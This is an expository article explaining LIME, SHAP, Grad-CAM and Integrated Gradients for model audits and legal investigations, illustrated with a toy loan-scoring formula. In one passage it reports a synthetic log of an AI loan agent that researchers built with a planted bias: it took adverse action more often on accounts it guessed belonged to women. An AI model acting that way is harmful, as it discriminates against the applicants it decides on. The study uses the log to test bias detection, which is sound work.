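# LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in Model Audits and Legal Investigations

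## What the four methods measure and how to choose among them

LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. Each attributes the model's output for a single input to parts of that input, such as the debts listed in a loan application, a region of an X-ray or a word in a paragraph. Auditors, regulators, journalists and expert witnesses use the results to document models, look for bias and reconstruct why a model made a particular decision.

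*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Grad-CAM, from the 2016 paper of the same name by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, marks the regions of an image that support a label. SHAP divides the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory; *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave it its name and present form. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients for neural networks. This method adds up the network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

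### From inputs to a decision

A trained model is a mathematical function that takes in features (such as income, debts or the pixels of an image) and returns a score. In lending, the score usually estimates how likely the applicant is to default. During training, a computer adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the outputs fit a set of past examples.

A score becomes a decision only when somebody chooses a cut-off and says what happens on either side of it. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that lending to someone with a fairly high probability of default can be sensible if the interest rate is high enough, and that refusing credit is not the same as predicting default. The distinction matters in a dispute because people chose the cut-off, and an attribution of the score contains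 no information about that choice.

A toy lender makes the parts visible. Its risk score is

f = 10 + 20d + 10l + 20dl

where d is 1 if the applicant has high debt and l is 1 if there is a late payment on file; otherwise each is 0. The application form also asks for job tenure, but tenure does not appear in the formula. Higher scores mean higher risk, and the lender refuses anyone who reaches 50. An applicant with neither problem scores 10, one with only a late payment 20, and one with only high debt 30. The applicant in question has both, scores 60, and gets a refusal. The last term, 20dl, is an interaction: it adds 20 points only when both problems are present.

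Anyone can read that formula, but real models are harder to interpret. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a bank whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions, into one score. Such a bank must give a rejected applicant a reason, but it has no single coefficient for "debt" to quote. Deep neural networks are even harder to interpret, which Selvaraju and colleagues, who mention image networks more than 200 layers deep, attribute to the lack of any breakdown into intuitive components. An analyst who has a model's weights can trace every multiplication and still find no explanation in terms of debts or late payments.

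Lundberg and Lee write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model has to be explained with a second, simpler model that approximates it. Financial supervisors also worry that complex models are hard to explain. FSI's *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper on how regulators can address the problem, names deep learning and large language models as the difficult cases.

### Attribution, and the vocabulary around it

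A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much credit it gets for the output. Sundararajan and colleagues define it relative to a reference input, which they call the baseline, because they argue that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For the refused applicant, a natural reference is someone with no high debt and no late payment, who scores 10, leaving 50 points to account for.

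Clearing the debt lowers the score from 60 to 20, a drop of 40, while clearing the late payment instead lowers it to 30, a drop of 30. These drops add up to 70, which is 20 more than the 50 points to be assigned, because both include the 20-point interaction. A method whose credits add up to 50 needs a rule for splitting the shared 20, and the lender's formula doesn't supply one. Two competent analysts can therefore report different numbers for the same decision without either making an arithmetic mistake. Job tenure should get zero if the question is what this formula computes.

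All four methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes the explanation after the model is trained. Zhong (2026), reviewing the field's terms in *GFGE*, describes the alternative as a model whose structure people can read directly. The four methods are also local, and each explains one output at a time. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over many decisions, and analysts often build one by pooling local explanations.

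Drawing conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single cases requires care. Ribeiro and colleagues warned from the start that a feature can matter a great deal across the whole population and hardly at all for one person, or the reverse. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger result. If all one knows about a model is that it is a decision tree, of any depth, the SHAP values for one case rule out no pattern of decisions on a random sample of other cases. If the tree's depth is known to be limited, they can rule out some patterns.

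The gradient measures how fast the output changes when each input changes by a tiny amount while the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the gradient for an input is its coefficient. In other models, it depends on the input values. For example, if d could take values between 0 and 1, the toy score's gradient for debt would be 20 for an applicant with a clean payment record and 40 for one with a late payment. For neural networks, standard software computes gradients by working backwards from the output through the layers. The scores of tree models change in jumps, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and provides no useful information.

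### Four questions an auditor may ask

Zhong observes that a refused applicant wants to know why they were refused, whether the decision was fair, and what they could change to get a different result. An auditor will usually also ask whether the decision was correct. Each of these questions requires different evidence.

| Question | In the loan example | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the output depend on? | Debt and late payment, not tenure | Feature attribution |
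| Does the model treat groups differently? | Cannot be seen from one applicant | Outcomes for many people, with group membership |
| Was the decision correct? | Depends on whether the file is accurate and whether the applicant would have repaid | Checked records, repayment data, facts outside the model |
| What would have changed it? | Clearing either the debt or the late payment | Counterfactual test: change an input and rerun the model |

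Attribution methods address how a model's output depends on its inputs, but in ordinary use they explain the score and not the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a scoring formula with three yes-or-no inputs in which SHAP gives the third input 10 of the 22 points, more than either of the others. Yet that input can never change the decision, because it adds to the score only when one of the other two is present, and by then the score has already reached the cut-off. An analyst who reported the third input as the main reason for the decision would be wrong, although the SHAP calculation was right. Attribution also describes dependence only within the computation, so a large attribution to late payments is not evidence that late payments cause defaults.

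*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) distinguishes direct discrimination, in which a protected attribute such as ethnicity itself affects the decision, from induced discrimination, in which permitted features associated with that attribute take on a different influence. The toy formula has no field for ethnicity, but if late payments are more common in one ethnic group's files, its members will still be refused more often. Detecting this requires comparing outcomes across groups, because no single applicant's attribution would reveal it. Darapaneni and colleagues made such a comparison using the synthetic log of an AI agent that handled loan accounts and guessed the holders' sex from their names. The agent took adverse action on 36.9 per cent of the accounts it judged to be women's and 31.2 per cent of the rest. Because a difference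 in risk could have explained that gap, they also compared accounts at equal risk, and still found an average difference of 6 percentage points. They had planted the bias themselves, so the result shows that the comparison works but is not evidence about real lenders. After a comparison finds such a gap, attribution can help identify the features that contribute to it.

People most often expect too much of attributions when they use them to judge whether a decision was correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways a loan refusal can be wrong. The applicant might in fact have gone on to repay, or might have met the lender's own cut-off if the lender had used their true features and a true estimate of their probability of repayment. An attribution describes the model's computation and does not directly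 show whether either error occurred.

Freiesleben and colleagues consider a proposal from earlier legal scholarship to combine explanations with common sense. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise the chance of approval, for example, something must be wrong. They agree, but prove that even if the common-sense rule is correct and the LIME fit is close, the conflict shows only that the model's estimate is wrong for some application near the one being explained. Most models make such errors. They think a reversal is justified instead by a false entry in the file, a relevant fact that the model never took in, or a set of equally good models that disagree about the person.

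Suppose the late payment belongs to a different person with the same name. The correct score is then 30, and the lender should have approved the loan. The refusal would be wrong even if every attribution of the original 60 were flawless. The applicant can use an attribution to decide which entries in the file to check, but it doesn't prove that any of them is wrong.

Finding out what would have changed a decision requires a counterfactual test. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that flips the decision when changed, with no smaller subset that does the same. At a cut-off of 50, the refused applicant, who scores 60, has two: clearing the debt, which lowers the score to 20, and clearing the late payment, which lowers it to 30. At a cut-off of 25, clearing the debt is still enough, but clearing the late payment is not. At 15, the applicant has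 to clear both. The score and its attribution are the same in all three cases, so the attribution alone cannot distinguish them.

Counterfactuals take little compute and need no access to a model's internals, but they do not establish whether a decision was correct either. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reviews the ways in which automated decisions go wrong and is pessimistic about how often a counterfactual gives sufficient grounds for revoking a decision.

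### Choosing by access and by data

The methods an analyst can run depend first on access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights, gradients and activations, which are the intermediate values inside a network. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data and documentation. None of the four methods strictly requires this material, but it helps with questions that attribution leaves unanswered.

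Sources disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, because answers to queries accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but consider explanations based on them often unreliable. LIME and Kernel SHAP, the general version of SHAP, need only queries because they work by changing inputs and observing the output. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM need gradients. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let an auditor run computations on the weights while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a company can provide gradients without handing over its model.

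The type of data narrows the choice further. The figures below come from the papers that introduced the methods, except the entry on tree models, which follows Darapaneni and colleagues.

| Method | Access | Data and model | Inputs needed | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Queries only | Tables, text (by word), images (by patch); any model | The input, a way of altering it, the number of features to report | A short list of weighted features | Thousands of queries; with 5,000, under 3 seconds for a 1,000-tree model; about 10 minutes per image for a large network |
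| SHAP | Queries only for Kernel SHAP; the model file for faster versions | Mainly tables; also text and images split into words or patches; any model | The input and background data to stand in for absent features | One number per feature; with a base value they add up to the score | Exact calculation doubles with each added feature, so analysts sample; exact and fast for tree models |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Images, text, tables; neural networks and other smooth models | The input and a reference input | One number per input value; they add up to the score minus the reference score | 20 to 300 passes through the network |
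| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations | Images; convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns | The image, the label to explain, a layer of the network | A coarse heatmap of regions that support the label | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |

The timings for LIME are from 2016, and current hardware is much faster, but the number of queries is less outdated. At 5,000 queries per explanation, an audit of 1,000 refusals requires five million calls to the model, which matters if a vendor charges for calls or limits their rate. LIME can work from yes-or-no answers, but each answer carries less information than a score would.

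The doubling in the SHAP row is harmless for small models. If the toy lender records tenure only as long or short, its three inputs have eight possible combinations, so eight queries cover the entire model. But twenty two-valued inputs have about a million combinations, and thirty have about a billion.

For a credit model made of trees, SHAP is usually the best choice if the auditor can get the model file, and Integrated Gradients can't be used. An auditor who can only query the model has to choose between LIME and Kernel SHAP. The same is true of a language model behind a company's interface, but if the weights are open, the auditor can also use Integrated Gradients. For X-rays and photographs, Grad-CAM takes the least computation to show roughly which parts of the image support a label. On two standard networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, its heatmap is a grid of 14 by 14 cells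 stretched over the whole picture, which is too coarse to show whether a small mark or the tissue beside it supported the label.

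## LIME: fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) alters copies of an input, gets the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple model to those scores. The simple model is usually a linear formula, and its coefficients are the explanation. This surrogate model should imitate the real one near the input, but it may be badly wrong elsewhere.

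### The procedure

LIME first translates the input into a list of on/off features that a person can understand. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish these from the features the model uses. A text model may turn each word into a long list of numbers, but LIME describes the text only by which words are present. Every feature is on in the original input.

LIME then switches off random sets of features. In the 2016 version it picks at random how many features to keep, and then which ones. It converts each copy back into a form the model accepts, queries the model, and gives the copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original:

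π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is the copy and D measures the distance between them. The kernel width, σ, sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. An unaltered copy has weight 1.

Finally, LIME looks for the linear formula g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the copies, f(z) is the model's score, and z′ is the copy written with each feature marked on or off. Each squared gap between model and formula is multiplied by the copy's weight. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for formulas with up to K features and to infinity beyond that, so the analyst chooses K and gets at most K features back. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they choose K features with the Lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refit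 the coefficients by least squares.

They tested the method on models whose workings they knew, which classified book and DVD reviews using at most ten words from any one review. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. They also described cases where it fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of image patches explains the label, because the tone covers the whole image. If a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear formula.

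### Switching features off in text, images and tables

For text, LIME deletes words, removing every occurrence of a word at once unless the user asks it to treat positions separately. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME attributed the classifier's output partly to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

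For images, LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and hides some of them. In the 2016 paper, the hidden patches are grey. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the later default, which hides each patch independently with a probability of one half and fills the hidden ones with their own average colour. They note that if the filling resembles the original, the patch can get a coefficient near zero even when the model relies on that patch. An even stretch of snow, for instance, hardly changes when filled with its average colour.

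Tables are harder, because a debt or an age can't be absent. By default, LIME sorts each numeric column into four bins holding equal shares of the training data, and a feature counts as on if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the applicant's. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, for each copy and column, the software picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. On average, a copy therefore matches the applicant in only a quarter of the numeric columns, so with twelve such columns, a "nearby" applicant typically differs in nine.

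The software also draws each column's values separately, so it can create a record of a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists ignoring such links between features as one reason LIME's explanations can be inconsistent.

### The husky and wolf experiment

In LIME's best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the photograph had snow or a light background at the bottom.

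The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky on snow labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same images with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

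| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the images a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. The shortcut was also strong, easy to see and already familiar to the researchers. The experiment is good evidence that LIME can help people recognise such a shortcut, but weak evidence that it would help them find a subtle one that nobody had planted.

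### Kernel width in the loan example

The toy lender's applicant, with high debt and a late payment, scores 60. Leaving out job tenure, LIME can make three altered copies, which score 30 with only the debt, 20 with only the late payment and 10 with neither. If all four combinations get equal weight, the best linear fit is

g = 5 + 30d + 20l

so debt gets 30 and the late payment 20. The fit predicts 55 for the applicant and not 60, because a linear formula has no term for the interaction.

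Suppose instead that only the applicant and the two copies with one problem cleared carry any weight. The best fit becomes

g = −10 + 40d + 30l

which matches all three exactly and credits debt with 40 and the late payment with 30. For someone with neither problem it predicts −10, whereas the model gives 10.

Both are correct LIME explanations of the same refusal. The kernel width determines which of the two, or which value between them, the analyst gets. The calculations in the table below set D² to the number of features switched off, assume that every combination is equally common among the copies, and use plain least squares.

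| Kernel width σ | Weight of a copy with one problem cleared | Debt | Late payment | Fitted score (model: 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 34.6 | 24.6 | 58.6 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 31.2 | 21.2 | 56.2 |
| Very large | 1 | 30 | 20 | 55 |

Two opposing experts who report 40 and 30 for debt may both have done the work properly, but nobody can tell unless both state the width. The last row is the only one where the two credits add up to the 50 points that separate this applicant from one with neither problem. LIME doesn't require the credits to add up to that difference. Kernel SHAP solves the same kind of regression but uses weights chosen so that they do.

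LIME's default width for tabular data is nearer the bottom of this table than the top. The LIME documentation gives it as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. At that width, a copy that differs in every column gets 41 per cent of full weight under the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg give for the software. That formula uses 2σ² where the 2016 paper uses σ², so the same width σ gives different weights in the two formulas.

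Other packages that run LIME change the width again. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the original software, sets it to 25, while LIME's own default for a table of twelve columns is about 2.6. DIANNA's *lime_image* also uses 25, against 0.25 in LIME. LIME's usual distance for images never exceeds 1, so a width of 25 makes all copies count almost equally. The image explainer from the research project DEEL uses a width of 45, a different distance and only 150 copies. Reporting that a LIME analysis used "default settings" therefore doesn't describe it adequately.

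### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that with enough copies, LIME's coefficients for tables settle on fixed values, and they worked out a formula for them. It is simplest when the kernel is wide:

coefficient = p/(p − 1) × (average score of copies in the applicant's bin − average score of all copies)

where p is the number of bins per column. The toy lender's features have two values each, so p is 2. Copies with high debt score 45 on average and all copies score 30, which gives 2 × 15 = 30 for debt, as in the equal-weight fit. With a wide kernel, then, LIME compares averages over an artificial population and reveals little about the applicant's immediate surroundings.

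Some of their results are reassuring. If the model ignores a feature, such as job tenure, LIME gives it a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. If the model is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found the same proportionality in a slightly simplified version of LIME.

However, the factor of proportionality depends on the settings and can be zero. In the earlier paper, they applied LIME to the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally. At a width of 1, LIME returned coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and at a width of 0.53 the second feature dropped out of the explanation. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

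In the default version, the width doesn't affect the coefficients of a linear model, but the bins do. For an input near the middle of evenly spread data, changing from four bins to five pushed all ten coefficients of a linear model close to zero. For a non-linear model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width varied, so an analyst would have reported the same feature as raising the output at one width and lowering it at another.

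Because of binning, two applicants who fall in the same bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. Nearly identical applicants can get very different explanations if a bin edge separates them. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more bins, or none, where exact values matter. They also recommend wide kernels and consider the default width satisfactory.

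Similar results hold for other kinds of data. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the limiting coefficients for text and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. Garreau and Mardaoui did the same for images and showed that the coefficients depend heavily on where the patch boundaries fall. They studied a detector that fires only if every pixel in a given shape is lit. A patch that contains the whole shape gets a coefficient of about 1, while four patches that share it get about one eighth each.

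### Random sampling and the variants that reduce it

These results describe what happens with very many copies. A real run uses a few thousand random copies, which change from run to run. How much the results differ between runs depends heavily on the set-up.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained one image twice, using 16,384 copies each time and changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. The two explanations overlapped by less than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports much better agreement over ten runs on each of 100 images. The rankings of the ten most important patches scored 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement.

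The two measures differ, and so do the kernels. Tan and colleagues blame weights so small that the regression's penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data and pulls the coefficients towards zero. Their formula gives a copy with 10 of 20 patches hidden a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With the distance that Garreau and Mardaoui report as the software's default, the same copy has a weight of about 0.5. The diagnosis is convincing for very narrow kernels but does not apply to LIME's image explainer as people usually install it.

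*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used LIME to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in tabular US census data, running it five times per person. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run than Kernel SHAP. Part of that gap may be due to Kernel SHAP's greater computation, since it averaged each of 1,500 feature combinations over 40 background records, while each LIME explanation used 5,000 altered copies of the person's record.

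Patel then rounded everyone's age in six different ways before it reached the model. In four of the six cases, the weight LIME gave age changed no more than it did when Patel reran LIME with nothing changed. An analyst who compares two single runs could easily mistake this noise for a real difference between applicants or model versions.

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but another seed can still give another answer. The direct remedy is more copies, and several variants also change how LIME draws them:

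- GLIME-Binomial, by Tan and colleagues, builds the weights into the draw. It keeps each feature with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and then weights all copies equally. At σ = 1 it would keep the applicant's debt in 73 per cent of copies. It approaches the same answer as LIME under their kernel and needs far fewer copies.
- DLIME takes its copies from real training records that share a label with the input's nearest neighbour. Tan and colleagues warn that such an approach may overfit.
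- ALIME adds small random changes to the input and measures closeness with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild the data.

*ABLE* (2025) lists CALIME and USLIME as further attempts to improve sampling. More realistic copies don't necessarily make explanations more stable. *Inpainting Insights* also tested two variants that fill the hidden patches with plausible content, and their rankings agreed less well than plain LIME's, at 0.852 and 0.723.

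### What to record

Someone else can repeat a LIME analysis only if the file lists its settings. The defaults below are those of the original software.

| Setting | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a feature | A column, with numbers in four bins | A distinct word | A superpixel |
| How LIME switches it off | Draws a value from another bin or category | Deletes the word everywhere | Fills the patch with its average colour |
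| Altered copies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum features reported | 10 | 10 | 100,000, in effect all |

The file should also name the package and its version, the model version, the output being explained and, for tables, the data used to set the bin edges. It should give the regression penalty and the random seed. Images need a second seed for dividing the image into patches, because the software picks one at random if none is set.

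The maximum number of features also determines how the software selects them. If the maximum is six or fewer, the software adds features to the fit one at a time. If it is higher, the software fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. Raising the maximum from six to seven can therefore change which features appear. Neither procedure is the Lasso described in the 2016 paper.

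The file should also include several runs with different seeds and the spread of each coefficient across them. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) keeps the division into patches fixed and summarises such runs by the average rank correlation between all pairs of runs.

For each run, the analyst should save the intercept, all the coefficients, the surrogate's prediction for the original input, and R², the share of the variation in scores that the fit accounts for. A large gap between the surrogate's prediction and the model's score is a warning, but a high R² is only mildly reassuring. In the loan example, the narrow fit has an R² of 1, compared with 0.93 for the equal-weight fit, yet it is 20 points off for an applicant with neither problem.

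## SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

Depending on the kernel width, LIME attributed 30 to 40 points to the toy lender's applicant's debt, including at least half of the 20-point interaction. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides interaction points like these using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for splitting a team's winnings among its members. The analyst still has to choose which applicants to compare this one with and how to represent a missing feature, and those choices can change the result as much as the kernel width changes LIME's.

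### Averaging over orderings

A reference applicant with no high debt and no late payment scores 10. We change that person's features to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the score. If debt goes first, it raises the score from 10 to 30, and the late payment then raises it to 60. If the late payment goes first, it adds 10 and debt then adds 40. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orderings, of which there are six when job tenure is included.

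| Order of change | Debt | Late payment | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, late payment, tenure | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Debt, tenure, late payment | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Tenure, debt, late payment | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Late payment, debt, tenure | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Late payment, tenure, debt | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Tenure, late payment, debt | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The averages add up to 50, the difference between 60 and 10. The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orderings:

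φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

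- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole difference, here 50 points.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal credit.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v, such as tenure, gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

Debt and the late payment each get half of the 20 shared points because of the symmetry axiom, so someone who rejects that axiom can reject the split.

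Statisticians were using Shapley values to explain linear regressions by 1987, and other researchers had applied them to single predictions before Lundberg and Lee wrote about them. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all give the same kind of explanation, a constant plus one number per feature. They also proved that, among explanations of this kind, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The constant and the feature numbers add up to the output (local accuracy), a missing feature gets zero (missingness), and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features (consistency). For example, if the toy lender raised the interaction from 20 points to 30, debt's credit would rise from 30 to 35.

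Some methods that look reasonable violate consistency. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) examines an older shortcut that follows an applicant's path down a decision tree and credits each feature with the change in score at its split, which amounts to adding the features in only one order. The paper gives examples of small trees in which making the model depend more on a feature lowers that feature's credit.

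### The background data

SHAP normally fills in the absent features from many background records, rather than from a single reference applicant, and averages the scores. Suppose the background contains two equally weighted applicants, one with neither problem and one with only a late payment. Against the first, debt gets 30 and the late payment 20. Against the second, who already has a late payment, debt gets 40 and the late payment 0. The SHAP values are the averages, 35 for debt and 10 for the late payment. They add up to 45, which is the applicant's score of 60 minus the average background score, called the base value, which is now 15.

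| Background, with equal weights | Base value | Debt | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Neither problem; late payment only | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| The three kinds of applicant who score below 50 | 20 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| All four kinds of applicant | 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Each row explains the same refusal using a different comparison. The third row shows why this applicant scored higher than the people the lender approves, and the fourth shows why the applicant scored higher than applicants in general. An expert who chose a single reference with high debt and a clean payment record would report 0 for debt and 30 for the late payment, and the arithmetic would be correct.

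*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background as part of the quantity being estimated. It warns in particular about K-means, a common way of shrinking a background by replacing groups of records with their averages. If half the applicants in the background have both a debt and a late payment and half have neither, the toy lender's base value is 35 and the SHAP values are 15 and 10. Averaging everyone into one record creates an applicant with half a debt and half a late payment, which changes the base value to 30 and the SHAP values to 17.5 and 12.5.

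The background also affects comparisons between features. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. For example, a lender's linear model might add 20 points for high debt and 20 for a late payment. If half the background has high debt but only a tenth has a late payment, an applicant with both gets a SHAP value of 10 for debt and 18 for the late payment.

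Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard this as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the two features alike. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree, arguing that a value further from the average does more to explain why the score is far from the average. Their reading is sensible if the question is what makes this applicant unusual, but an analyst should not present the gap between 18 and 10 as evidence that the lender penalises late payments more heavily.

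Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the uniqueness theorem guarantees one answer for each definition of v, but researchers have proposed many definitions. They prefer Baseline Shapley, which defines v using a single reference input. They prove a separate uniqueness result for it, though the analyst must still choose the reference input.

### Filling in absent features

SHAP can use a background in two main ways. Suppose it is estimating the score when all that is known about an applicant is that their debt is high. The *interventional* approach sets debt to high in every background record, leaves everything else alone, and averages the scores. The *conditional* approach, also called observational, averages only over people who actually have high debt, so the average also reflects whatever usually accompanies high debt.

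The difference matters when features are correlated. Suppose that all four combinations of debt and late payment are equally common. Suppose also that everyone with high debt has short job tenure and everyone else has long tenure. The refused applicant has short tenure, but the lender's formula doesn't use tenure.

| | Debt | Late payment | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
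| Conditional | 8.3 | 13.3 | 8.3 |

Under the conditional approach, short tenure implies high debt, so learning that tenure is short raises the expected score from 30 to 45. SHAP therefore splits debt's contribution equally between debt and tenure, and the late payment becomes the largest item. If the analyst leaves tenure out of the features, the conditional values return to 17.5 and 12.5, even though the model and every applicant's score have not changed.

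Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which produces interventional values. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, however debt and tenure are related in the outside world, so an input's effect should be measured by setting that input and leaving the others alone. They add that conditional values violate the dummy axiom as most people understand it. The axiom still holds for v, but v depends on correlations in the data as well as on the model.

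Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that they trained. The model used only three of ten features, but the conditional method also credited the other seven. They also showed that estimating conditional values directly from matching records can give every feature equal credit. This happens when nobody else in the data shares any of the applicant's exact values, so the applicant is the only match. Looser matching avoids this, but the result then depends on how loose the matching is.

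Interventional values have a different weakness, since they can depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a presentation to US insurance regulators, describes a model that uses age and height. To explain a prediction for a one-year-old, SHAP runs the model on one-year-olds of every height in the training data, including six feet. The model was not trained on any six-foot one-year-olds, so its outputs for them may be close to arbitrary, but they are still included in the average. If the data contain more six-foot people than two-foot people, the outputs for six-foot babies also get more weight than those for two-foot babies.

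Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that neither approach is satisfactory. Interventional values depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Conditional values require a separate model of how the features are related, and they change with the list of features, as in the tenure example. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers if only one listed a redundant feature.

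Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each approach suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value. They then set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their model was linear and its interventional values measure exactly the effect of setting one feature to its average.

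Their second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The trained model tended to rely on one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the true 40, because these values also gave credit to correlated genes that the model did not use. A biologist looking for genes to test would want those genes included even if this model did not use them.

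Chen and colleagues think most explanations should be true to the model. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that such explanations separate the model from the population it affects, which is unhelpful for judging its impact on people. Conditional values can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developer removed, although Chen and colleagues note that checking correlations can reveal this too. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third approach, which uses assumptions about which features cause which to separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. An analyst who uses this approach has to defend those assumptions.

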